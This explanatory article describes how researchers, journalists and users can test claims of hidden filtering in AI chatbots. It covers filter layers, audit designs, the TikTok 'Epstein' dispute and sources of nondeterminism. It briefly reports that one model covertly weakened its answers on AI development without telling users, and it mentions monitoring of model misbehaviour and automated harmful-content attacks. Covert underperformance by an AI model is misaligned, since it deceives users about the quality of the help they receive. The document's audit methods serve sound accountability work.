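# How independent parties can verify user claims of hidden filtering in AI products

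## Where AI products filter, and what counts as proof

Hidden filtering in an AI product means blocking, altering, rerouting or weakening an answer because of the topic or the user, without telling the user. Users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek often report it. For example, they describe getting an error when asking about a politician, or finding that a coding assistant has become useless on a single subject. Some of these reports are true and others have a more ordinary explanation, but the two can look identical to the user.

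Companies publish little about how their filters work, so the checking usually falls to outsiders such as academics, journalists, campaign groups and, occasionally, users. They cannot see the company's servers, so they send messages, record the responses, and try to work out which part of the product produced each one.

### The path of a message

A chatbot relies on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, using patterns from an enormous body of writing. The model is only one of the parts of the product that handle a user's question. Suppose someone opens a chatbot on a phone and asks which party is ahead in an upcoming election.

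The app sends the question to the company's servers, along with details such as the account and the language setting. It can also filter on the phone by checking the text against a word list. When it blocks a question this way, the user gets an instant notice, or presses send and nothing happens.

On the server, the question typically goes through an input classifier, a smaller program that scores text for risky subjects. A high score can trigger an error message, a canned reply or a handover to another model. Microsoft Azure and Google run filters like this on the inputs and outputs of the models they offer to developers, and the filters can interfere with legitimate work. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) used LLMs to judge social media posts, and the providers' filters flagged some of those posts. The study counted each block as a "yes" from the model.

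Next the product puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's words. Users normally don't see these instructions, which can steer the model away from a subject or towards a standard reply. To the user, the result looks like a polite deflection or an oddly careful tone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and that Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat product. A developer who reaches the same model through an API (a programmatic connection) writes a separate system prompt and would not get that fix. A message to the same model may also pass through different filters in the app, on the website and through the API.

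A router may then choose which model answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes one that picks between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". ChatGPT also has a safety router that may switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional chat, according to an OpenAI statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. Rerouting sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. The user sees a change in style, speed or quality, which the product may or may not label.

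The model itself can carry a filter in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the model generates each refusal afresh, the wording varies between attempts. It may also give a vague answer that leaves out the awkward facts instead of refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, looked for such gaps by comparing the model's answers with the reasoning text it produces before answering. Some of the information missing from the answers appeared in the reasoning.

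When a user asks about current polls, the model will probably search the web and draw on the pages it retrieves. A filter at this step removes certain sites or results. The answer still reads fluently, but it lacks sources that an ordinary web search would find.

The last filter is an output classifier, which scores the answer. If it blocks an answer that has already begun to appear, a stock sentence replaces the text, as users of DeepSeek's chatbot have seen. In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot answered many election questions with "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the code of Copilot's web page pointed to a separate blocking layer, which Microsoft had added in May 2024.

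An output filter can also be harder to notice. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) tests systems in which a second model rewrites an answer so that it passes the filter. In one subset, where the rewrite was a refusal tailored to the question, the original answers averaged 326 words and the replacements averaged 61. A product that worked this way could show its user a short, polite reply with no sign that it had replaced a longer one.

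Evidence that a product inspects messages does not show that it filters them, because some checks have nothing to do with the user's topic. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it had added monitoring to every externally deployed run in which that model uses tools, to catch misbehaviour by the model.

### From the symptom back to the layer

The form of a refusal gives a first clue to where it came from. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sent 14 models the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures, using whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Of the 156,486 responses they analysed, 3.3% were refusals.

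The study sorted the refusals into three kinds. An error refusal is a software error in place of a response. A canned refusal is the same text repeated in reply to clearly different questions. Any other refusal is a generated refusal, which the study detected by having another LLM compare the response with the Wikipedia page of the person asked about. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. Canned refusals came from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT and, rarely, from the Chinese model Wenxiaoyan. All the models produced generated refusals.

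Noels and colleagues treat errors and canned texts as signs of a separate filter around the model, and refusals generated by the model itself as signs of training. Stanusch and colleagues make much the same distinction between "active" moderation, a layer on top of the model, and "passive" moderation, which works through fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

This is only a reasonable working assumption, because a model can learn a stock sentence in training and repeat it word for word, and a system prompt can dictate one. Even a direct comparison of filter settings can mislead. Gemini returned far more errors with Google's default safety filters on than with most of them off, but the two runs also used different versions of Gemini, so the settings may not explain the whole difference.

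### What counts as hidden

A refusal that the user is told about is a disclosed filter. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's apps pass the request to a model from the less capable Opus line and notify the user. The API by default blocks the request and returns a reason with a category. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that at launch the same model also weakened its answers on frontier AI development without notice, a practice Anthropic abandoned after protests. Making answers worse with no refusal, visible switch or notice is silent degradation, which clearly meets the definition of hidden filtering.

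Disclosure can be partial, though. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes testers who ran Fable 5 on a set of long tasks and found it switching to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log event, not in the response, so anyone who read only the responses would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

A published policy may also be too general to count as notice. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both their websites and their APIs, and concluded that the websites filter more. Google and OpenAI both publish content policies, but according to the paper, neither discloses that the rules apply differently by interface. A careful claim of hidden filtering therefore specifies what the company disclosed, to whom, and where.

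Whether a change counts as filtering also depends on the reason for it. When ChatGPT users reached a usage limit on GPT-5, OpenAI had a mini version of the model handle their remaining questions. The mini version is weaker and gives worse answers, but the switch depended only on how much someone had used the product, regardless of the topic or anything else about the user, so it would be a mistake to report it as filtering.

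It is hardest to distinguish a deliberate filter from a bias that a model picked up in training. Noels and colleagues cite a finding by Ahmed and Knockel that even Western models avoid subjects prohibited in China when the prompt is in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but not when it is in Traditional Chinese. This is probably because censors had already shaped the Simplified Chinese text from which the models learned. The user sees the same gap that a deliberate rule would leave, even if nobody at the company chose it.

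Researchers differ on what counts as censorship. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) counts a refusal as censorship only when it can trace the refusal to political sensitivity rather than safety rules or lack of knowledge, and it excludes omissions and slanted framing. Noels and colleagues include omissions but do not try to establish intent, which they consider often impossible to assess, and they use the word "censorship" loosely. Both approaches make sense for a survey of many models, but they help less with a complaint that a particular company is secretly blocking something, because that complaint is about intent. It is safer to establish the behaviour before arguing about the reason for it.

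### Four questions, and what a screenshot can answer

A verifier has to establish, in order, whether the reported event happened, whether it recurs, whether it depends on the alleged trigger, and what causes it.

A screenshot can only help show whether the event happened, and it is imperfect evidence because anyone can edit it or crop out the earlier message that triggered the response. An exported transcript with the time, app version and model name is better. An error message is easy to identify, but deciding whether an answer has been weakened takes judgement. When Lipphardt and colleagues compared ChatGPT's website with its API, their two human annotators rated the website's answer as more filtered for 3 of the 100 statements. Claude Haiku 4.5, an LLM that judged the same pairs, did so for 78.

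Recurrence matters because LLM output is partly random and people share strange results rather than normal ones. If a chatbot refuses one harmless question in a thousand for reasons unrelated to the subject, a million questions about an election will produce about a thousand refusals, any of which could make a convincing screenshot. A refusal that doesn't recur may still have come from a filter, since companies change their filters. Stanusch and colleagues retested Copilot after three months with questions about the EU election and found that the share it blocked in English had dropped from 90% to 30%.

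A behavior can recur reliably for reasons unrelated to its supposed trigger. A chatbot that refuses every question about one candidate may be refusing every question about elections, or every question from that account. To find out, testers need a control prompt that matches the suspect prompt but lacks the feature said to trigger the filter. Stanusch and colleagues, for example, used two versions of a question that differed only in whether they said "US election" or "EU election", and submitted each version several times.

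Lipphardt and colleagues, by contrast, included no harmless statements. This limitation, which they acknowledge, is serious because ChatGPT's website answers were also about twice as long as its API answers, a difference with no obvious connection to filtering. Without a harmless baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the contrast between the two interfaces is due to the sensitive topics.

Cause comes last because outsiders have the least evidence about it. Lipphardt and colleagues accept that they cannot tell deliberate policy from technical constraints. Sometimes the explanation may be as simple as a typo. Among the refusals that Noels and colleagues list is one in which the French model Mistral gave no information about a "Clara Petei", citing the limits of its training data. The name is a misspelling of Clara Petacci, which may fully explain the refusal. Even if a verifier cannot establish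 the cause, it is still worth publishing that a named product, on a given date, blocks one subject and not a closely matched one.

### The methods and where they come from

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed one of these methods, the audit study, in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the replies.

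In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed five designs for applying this approach to internet platforms. A code audit examines the algorithm itself. They expected little from it, partly because companies keep their code secret and partly because nobody can predict how a complicated system will behave just by reading its code. A noninvasive user audit asks ordinary users what they saw, or collects their records, which leaves the platform undisturbed but makes causes difficult to infer. A scraping audit sends a platform repeated automated queries. A sock-puppet audit uses programs that pose as users. A crowdsourced audit, which they thought the most promising design, uses real people instead of those programs. They also cautioned that one odd result proves little, because it "might occur for any number of reasons", and that only a pattern shows a problem.

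Most of today's methods come from that list. A differential test compares two runs that differ in only one respect, such as one word, one account or one interface, as the résumé experiment did with employers instead of a chatbot. Tests for model swaps compare a product's answers with those of a known model to see whether the user is getting the advertised model. In a sock-puppet audit, researchers now typically create accounts that differ in one chosen trait, and in a crowdsourced audit, many users run set tasks or donate records of their own use.

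Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) point out in their review, *Auditing Algorithms*, that the material being audited keeps changing, so repeating audits over time has become more important. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that tracks refusals by OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and can detect policy changes the companies never announced.

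App instrumentation (recording what an app sends, receives and stores) does not exactly match any of the 2014 designs. It is closest to the code audit, because every app and web page gives the user a little of the company's code. The evidence for a separate election filter in Copilot came from that kind of code.

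## Turning a complaint into a claim that can be tested

Complaints about hidden filtering usually include an explanation. A user who writes "the chatbot is covering up for the senator" has seen something, perhaps a refusal or an error, and has decided why it happened. A tester can often check within minutes what the user saw, but the explanation is much harder to check, and the user may have heard it from someone else.

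### Where users' explanations come from

Researchers call these explanations folk theories, meaning informal accounts of how a system works that people put together from experience and use to decide what to do. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* retells the standard example, which comes from a 1986 study of home heating. Some people think a thermostat is a switch that turns the heat on and off to hold a temperature, while others think it is a valve, so that a higher setting makes the heat come faster. The valve theory is wrong for most homes, but someone who believes it still ends up with a warm house, and so has little reason to give it up.

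In *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, Eslami and colleagues (2016) studied Facebook users' folk theories of how the News Feed worked. They interviewed 40 people before, during and after showing them alternatives to what Facebook's algorithm had picked for the feed. The 10 theories they identified show how many explanations a single product can give rise to, but the study can't establish how common each theory is because the participants, though varied, weren't a random sample.

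People often build these theories by comparing one result with another. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey about shadowbanning, the practice of hiding someone's posts without telling them. Users who diagnosed their own shadowban most often relied on a drop in engagement (44%) or on checking from a second account (42%). Checking from a second account is a crude differential test and can be quite informative. A drop in engagement is much weaker evidence, because an audience can lose interest for reasons unrelated to the platform. Even researchers can misread such comparisons. Ibrahim and Girmay's own audit found a large apparent gap in reach that vanished when they compared accounts instead of hourly view counts.

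Savolainen (2022), in *The shadow banning controversy*, uses the term "algorithmic folklore" for beliefs and stories about moderation that users pass on informally, sometimes in conflict with the official account. Because these stories spread, a count of reports can overstate how many people saw a failure themselves. Of a thousand people who say that an app is censoring a subject, a few dozen may have seen a message fail, while many more only read about it. Even those few dozen may have tried a word only because of a viral post, and then described the result in the post's terms.

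Studies of chatbot users find the same habits, and find that users are also tempted to treat the software as a person. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to manipulative design in chatbots. Participants explained the same kind of behaviour in quite different ways, and some attributed human-like reasoning to a system they knew to be statistical. Their explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

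Experience also affects how users interpret a nonsensical answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a finding by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro that people with a computing background or long practice with LLMs treated such an answer as an error and carried on, whereas novices saw it as something the model had done of its own accord. The same answer can therefore lead one user to report a bug and another to make an accusation, which is a good reason to ask users for the answer itself before asking what they think it means.

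*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that researchers and policymakers also hold folk theories, and that "folk" describes the type of explanation, not the person giving it. It also cites focus groups in which people's theories about chatbots shaped how they used them. A user who suspects a filter may start rephrasing questions to get around it, and after a few rounds the transcript no longer shows how the chatbot treats an ordinary question.

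### How far to trust users and companies

Users who complain of hidden filtering are often right that something happened, even when they are wrong about the mechanism. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* describes how Carolina Are, a social media scholar and pole-dancing instructor, documented that Instagram quietly kept pole-dancing posts off its Explore pages and out of the "Recent" tab for hashtags. The article also describes a patent that Meta, Instagram's owner, filed in 2011 for a system that hides a blocked comment from everyone except the person who wrote it. The patent doesn't prove that Meta used the system, but it does show that suspecting one isn't paranoid.

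Companies have reasons to keep quiet about filtering. Gillespie writes in *Do Not Recommend* (2022) that many platforms reduce the reach of posts they don't want to remove, and that some have never publicly acknowledged doing so. Chatbots can also be weakened covertly, as Claude Fable 5 was on AI development.

A company's flat denial is poor evidence, because a company would probably deny filtering in secret whether or not it was doing so. Outsiders also assume that a platform knows its own algorithms best, and the platform can exploit this to make users doubt what they have correctly worked out. Cotter (2023) calls this "black box gaslighting" in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*.

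The concept of gaslighting is useful, but someone who treats every denial as gaslighting has a theory that nothing could disprove. A denial deserves more weight when it includes details that outsiders can check, such as the time of an outage or the number of accounts affected. Without such details, it should be recorded alongside the complaint as a second untested claim.

### From complaint to prediction

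TikTok is a short-video app, not a chatbot, but a dispute there in January 2026 shows the whole process of turning a complaint into a test. On 22 January, TikTok's US business passed to a joint venture with mostly American investors. One of them was Oracle, a cloud computing company run by Larry Ellison, an ally of President Trump. Three days later, the US service began to break down.

By Monday 26 January, users were sharing screenshots of a warning they received when they tried to send the word "Epstein" in a direct message. According to NPR's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026), TikTok told them that the message might violate its community guidelines and had not been sent, "to protect our community". Jeffrey Epstein was a convicted sex offender whose past connection to Trump had troubled the administration for months, and many users concluded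 that TikTok's new owners were censoring the name to protect the president.

The first step is to state the observation, using only what a user could have seen on the screen. Here it would be: "On 26 January 2026, some US accounts that sent the single word 'Epstein' as a direct message got a guidelines warning, and the message did not go out." Small details are easy to lose at this stage. A widely shared post on X left out an important one when it claimed that TikTok censored the name "when mentioned" in US users' messages, not just when sent on its own.

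Next, the tester separates the observation from the explanation. When people skip this step, compatible findings can seem to conflict. In *TikTok users blocked from writing the word 'Epstein' in direct messages?*, the San Diego television station KGTV checked whether the block occurred and concluded, "It's true." In *Gavin Newsom vows to investigate TikTok censoring Trump-critical posts*, The Daily Dot considered why it occurred and reported that the censorship claims "appeared to be false".

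The office of Gavin Newsom, California's governor, treated the two questions as one. The Star's *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026) notes that the office announced it had "independently confirmed instances" of TikTok suppressing criticism of Trump, but did not elaborate. IBTimes UK's *TikTok Probes 'Epstein' Block in DMs* reports that the office had sent "Epstein" in a test message and received the same warning. This was a sensible test and it confirmed that the block was real, but to show that TikTok was suppressing criticism of Trump, the office also needed to know whether other words triggered the warning.

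The third step is to list rival explanations, including mundane ones. TikTok might have banned the name deliberately, or an automated filter might have flagged it by mistake. Techdirt's *Hey Gavin Newsom! Investigating TikTok’s Moderation Is Just As Unconstitutional* points out that such mistakes are inevitable on a service of this size. TikTok might also have restricted particular accounts, or the messaging system might have failed for reasons unrelated to the name.

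The tester then writes down what each explanation predicts. The original complaint was about "Epstein" alone, so the useful comparisons are a harmless word alone and "Epstein" inside a sentence.

| Explanation | "Epstein" alone | "test" alone | "Epstein" in a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter targets the name anywhere in a message | Blocked | Sent | Blocked |
| A filter targets the name only when it is the whole message | Blocked | Sent | Sent |
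| A fault blocks many one-word messages | Blocked | Blocked | Sent |
| TikTok has restricted the sender's account | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Messages fail at random | Sometimes blocked | Sometimes blocked | Sometimes blocked |

A deliberate ban and a mistaken filter share the first two rows because they would look the same from outside. This test can't distinguish them, but it can show whether it is worth trying to.

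The last step is to choose a test for which the explanations predict different results. Much of the evidence people shared failed this requirement. Sending "Epstein" again could weaken the idea of random failure but would not rule out the other explanations. The post on X also claimed that users in the United Kingdom could send the name freely. Either a policy of the US owners or a fault in US data centres would leave British users unaffected, so this claim does not distinguish between them.

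In NPR's tests, some users could send the name and others could not. This inconsistency suggests a fault, but it would also fit a staged rollout, in which a company releases a change to a fraction of accounts first. TikTok's statement that it had no rules against sharing the name didn't rule out a filter either, because a filter can block a word that no rule mentions.

### What happened when someone sent "test"

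*All the ways TikTok is broken* (Lawler, 2026), published by the technology news site The Verge, reported that TikTok was blocking many harmless one-word messages, including "test", while a sentence containing "Epstein" went through. This comparison could help distinguish between the possible explanations for the blocking.

Only the third row of the table fits that pattern. Two messages that took seconds to send were more useful for settling the matter than all the screenshots of "Epstein". The sentence containing the name rules out a filter that blocks the name wherever it appears, but not one that blocks it only when it is the whole message. The word "test" makes that second kind of filter unlikely, since nobody has an obvious political reason to ban that word.

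The result is still limited because it came from a newsroom's quick check while much of the app was malfunctioning. A more careful tester would have used several accounts, tried other surnames, varied the order of the messages in case one warning made the next more likely, and repeated everything once the service recovered. If "test" had then gone through and "Epstein" had not, the original complaint would have become plausible again.

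The result also doesn't show what caused the fault. A power cut doesn't obviously explain why a one-word message would trigger a warning about community guidelines. When NPR updated its story on 27 January, TikTok was still reviewing the exact cause. The safest conclusion is that the block did not single out Epstein's name, at least where The Verge tested it.

A complaint about a chatbot goes through the same steps, but the claim needs more detail because a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot is filtering criticism of Senator A. A testable version might read: "In the phone app, on a free account, in English, during the first week of March, the chatbot refuses to answer 'What has Senator A been criticised for?' in at least 10 of 20 new chats, and refuses to answer the same question about Senator B in no more than 2 of 20." The numbers are a matter of judgement, but the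 tester should fix them before sending the first message. If the chatbot refuses both questions equally often, the claim has failed. The chatbot may still be filtering criticism of politicians in general, but testing that claim requires a different control prompt.

### The missing videos

TikTok users also reported that political videos would not upload or were getting no views. In Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026), eight academics, led from New York University, analyzed these reports and divided the complaints into three allegations. The first was that users couldn't post criticism of Trump or of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), or that such posts got no views. The second was that TikTok had suppressed videos after the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, a protester in Minneapolis. The third was that the For You feed, TikTok's main stream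 of recommended videos, had become much less political.

If the new owners were filtering politics, public posts about politics should have fallen at some point after 22 January while posts on other subjects continued as usual. An outage should have reduced public posts on every subject at once, on 25 January, after which they should have recovered.

The team tracked public videos from 1 to 29 January by keyword. The political keywords included "ice", "trump", "epstein", "alex pretti" and "renee good", the name of a woman an ICE agent had killed. The comparison keywords were "recipe" and "oscar". *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026), NPR's report on the study carried by Michigan Public, gives a total of more than 100,000 videos.

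Posts on all of these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January. Posts about ICE and the two Minneapolis deaths had recovered about 24 hours later. Total views of both political and non-political videos also plunged after the outage, then began to recover. The recipe posts make this evidence persuasive, because without them, a graph of posts about ICE collapsing three days after a Trump ally bought into the company would have looked like proof of censorship.

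The timing also fits what was known about the outage, not all of which came from the companies. Oracle said that weather had cut the power at one of its data centres. The researchers noted that a severe winter storm had caused power cuts across the mid-Atlantic and the South between 24 and 26 January, and that Oracle had three data centres in the storm's path, in Ashburn, Virginia. However, The Verge reported in its running coverage, preserved in TechYes' *Tiktok us trump oracle broken rumors power outage* (2026), that Oracle's cloud status page listed no outages. This is a reason to be wary of status pages, but it is much weaker evidence than the nationwide collapse in posts about recipes.

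The analysis could not address every complaint. The researchers had no access to private messages, so they could examine the word "Epstein" only in public posts. They also couldn't see what appeared in any individual's For You feed, so they used total views as a rough substitute when testing the third allegation. They asked readers to donate their TikTok data so they could test it properly.

Even among public posts, the researchers could have missed a small filter. TikTok might have hidden a few videos without disturbing the overall trend. It might also have removed posts criticising Trump while posts praising him, with the same keywords, offset the drop. The researchers would also have missed a filter on some other subject. Benjamin Guinaudeau, the study's first author, told NPR that researchers could spot massive changes, such as the disappearance of all political content, but that subtle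 ones were "nearly impossible" to detect without more data from TikTok. The result is therefore strong evidence against a broad political purge, but it provides very little evidence about whether TikTok removed posts selectively.

The team also warned against accusing companies based on a few anecdotes. If the public will believe that a company favours the government whatever it does, the company may decide that it might as well favour it and collect the benefits. The researchers call this the "Suspect's Dividend". They offer it as an argument, not a finding, but it gives campaigners a practical reason to test a complaint before spreading it.

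### What came of California's inquiry

Newsom asked the California Department of Justice to determine whether TikTok was breaking state law. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) recorded the inquiry as "under deliberation" on 27 January. As of early December 2026, neither the governor's office nor the department appears to have published a result.

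California may never have had much of a case against TikTok. Techdirt argued at the time that the inquiry would fail even if every report was accurate, because the First Amendment protects a private platform's decisions about what to carry. It cited the Supreme Court's *Moody* ruling, which arose from attempts by Texas and Florida to restrict how platforms moderate. Under that ruling, a state may not interfere with private speech to create its own idea of political balance. On that view, TikTok could openly ban all criticism of Trump without breaking the law. California's silence is therefore no more informative than TikTok's denial, since the state might have had nothing to prosecute whether or not anyone was filtering.

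## Why reports fail to reproduce: device, version, account, region and chance

In early March 2026, Anthropic began looking into complaints that Claude Code, its coding assistant, had got worse. The users were right, but the company could not reproduce the problem at first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each of which affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule.

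On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On 26 March, it released a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Staff missed this partly because an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. On 16 April, the company added a system prompt instruction telling Claude to write less, which also made its code worse.

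None of this was hidden filtering, because it didn't depend on the topic or on who the user was. But a user who hit the bug while writing election software, for example, could have concluded that Claude was sabotaging work on that subject. An outsider who checked in a new session would have found nothing wrong and might have accused the user of lying. Differences between two people's setups can hide a real filter or make an ordinary bug look like one, so a tester has to know what those differences are.

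### Devices, app versions and server settings

The same app can behave differently on two devices because companies release features separately for iPhones, Android phones and the web, and people install updates at different times. If a company adds a list of blocked words to its newest Android app, a tester with an iPhone or last month's Android version won't see the filter. An old app can also cause a false alarm if its user can't access the best model. For example, OpenAI says users of Codex, its coding tool, need at least version 0.153.0 of the command-line program to use the GPT-6 Astra model.

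Two people with the same phone and app version can get different results, because companies also use server settings to turn features on for some accounts and off for others. Reinstalling the app won't change those settings. Sometimes the app shows a feature that the server has turned off. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warned that the phone apps were showing a "Verify age" option to accounts that could not use it. A user who tapped it and found it didn't work might reasonably have suspected a block on the account, when the app was showing the option by mistake.

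These server settings let companies run staged rollouts and A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company assigns users to groups at random and compares how the groups behave. With either method, a true report can look false because the tester's account is in a different group from the user's.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September and October alone describe rollouts by plan, country, operating system and app version. According to the 26 October entry, some Plus and Pro subscribers may see the model GPT-6.1 Terra in a default setting where others see GPT-6.1 Sol. Two such subscribers could ask ChatGPT the same political question, get answers of different quality, and mistakenly attribute the difference to the political subject rather than the model.

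### The account and its history

The subscription plan often determines the model. In early December 2026, ChatGPT's Free and Go plans used GPT-5.6 Luna, while GPT-6 Sol was still rolling out to the more expensive plans, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The same menu choice can also lead to different models. "Latest" means GPT-6.2 on accounts with the new menu and GPT-6 on accounts that still have the old one.

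Usage limits can change the model in the middle of a test. When a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan uses up the weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT switches automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. Suppose a tester asks 30 harmless control questions and then 30 suspect ones, and the switch happens halfway through. The suspect answers will be worse, and the tester will wrongly conclude that they were filtered. If the suspect questions came first, the switch would make the control answers worse and could hide a real filter. Alternating the two kinds of question largely prevents both errors.

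Accounts can also differ in their estimated age. ChatGPT estimates whether each user is under 18 from signals such as the topics discussed, the times of day the user is active and the age of the account. Accounts estimated to be under 18 get extra restrictions on subjects such as graphic violence, romantic role play and extreme dieting. The estimate can change, so an adult who has written horror stories with ChatGPT for a year may suddenly get refusals. OpenAI discloses the filter by emailing the user and showing a prompt when this happens, but users can miss the email.

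Researchers' new test accounts may be especially likely to get age-based restrictions because they have almost no history. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT defaults to the safer experience when it has incomplete information about someone's age. OpenAI doesn't publish how often new accounts get these restrictions. Testers should check an account's age category in its settings before comparing the account with anyone else's.

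A chatbot that remembers earlier chats may avoid a subject because its user once asked it to. Earlier messages in the same chat also affect its answers, since the model processes the whole conversation before each reply. A joke in the third message may cause a refusal in the twelfth. For *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots using fresh accounts with no history to avoid such effects.

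Testing with a fresh account helps isolate a filter, but it can miss the problem a user reported. The Claude Code bug affected only old sessions, so a tester using a new account with no history was less likely to see it. It is better to start with the user's own account and conversation, and to clear the history only after reproducing the problem.

### Region, language and date

A filter may block far more prompts in one language than in another. When Stanusch and colleagues tested Microsoft's Copilot in 2024, it blocked 93% of their English prompts about the EU election and 23% of the Greek ones. A user who tried to confirm an English speaker's complaint by prompting in Greek would probably have failed.

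The comparison between topics can also depend on language. On 20 matched pairs of prompts, Copilot's block rates for US and EU election questions differed by only two percentage points across ten languages. In Dutch, however, it blocked 45% of the US questions and 25% of the EU ones. Someone who tested only in Dutch would have reported that Copilot specifically protected American politics.

Steel and colleagues found a large gap between English and French in a Gemini model accessed through its API. Their automated attacks, designed to make the model produce harmful material, succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French runs. They ran at most 30 attacks in each language, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The rates for ChatGPT's API were closer, at 67% and 57%.

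Location can affect filtering independently of language. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the EU later than elsewhere, so in January 2026 a tester in Germany could have failed to reproduce a restriction that an American had described accurately. Some phones also have filters that turn on only in certain regions. A virtual private network (VPN) is only a partial remedy because it makes a connection appear to come from another country without changing the phone's region setting or the country of the app store account.

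Finally, the product may have changed since the report. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API without renaming it (OpenAI, *Model release notes*, 2026). Three days later, it retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but kept them in the API. A tester could still have used the API to check an old complaint about GPT-4o, but the result might not have applied to ChatGPT (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026).

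OpenAI announced those changes, but many updates happen silently, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a model's behavior can change while its name stays the same. An update can make a true report impossible to confirm. It can also lead to a false one if someone compares last month's answer about one politician with today's answer about another.

### Chance

A chatbot may answer a question once and refuse it the next time, even on the same account, phone and day. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and chat apps generally don't let users change it.

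This randomness can easily produce false evidence of bias. Suppose a chatbot randomly refuses one in ten questions about senators, whichever senator is named. Someone who asks once about Senator A and once about Senator B has a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) of seeing A refused and B answered. If a thousand people try this, about 90 will get screenshots that seem to show bias in A's favor. About 90 others will get the opposite result, but those who already suspected bias in A's favor are unlikely to post it.

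Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary by giving 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures and with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices). Another LLM labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Between 18% and 28% of the requests got more than one label, depending on the model. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

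The large models in commercial products may behave more consistently than these small ones, but the differences between topics are still useful. Responses varied by far the most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for self-harm requests. Complaints about hidden filtering are probably most common on topics where responses vary, because a refusal surprises people most when the request seems acceptable. Larsen recommends ten samples per request when combining temperatures, which is reasonable for learning what a model usually does but can easily miss rare behavior.

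Testers who use an API can often set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. The same prompt can still get different answers at this setting, though in theory it shouldn't. Larsen's models changed labels on 5% to 12% of requests at temperature zero, but some of those changes came from inconsistency in the LLM that did the labelling.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 giving it as "New York City".

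The same prompt can produce different answers because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting the two large numbers first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. An AI server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

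When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers came out the same. But in a speed test with a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds to do what the standard software did in 26, which gives companies a reason not to adopt it.

Temperature-zero answers can change even when each request runs alone. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that they could depend on whether the server reused stored work from an earlier request. The number and type of chips can also affect the answer, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and a small early difference can lead a reasoning model to follow a different line of thought.

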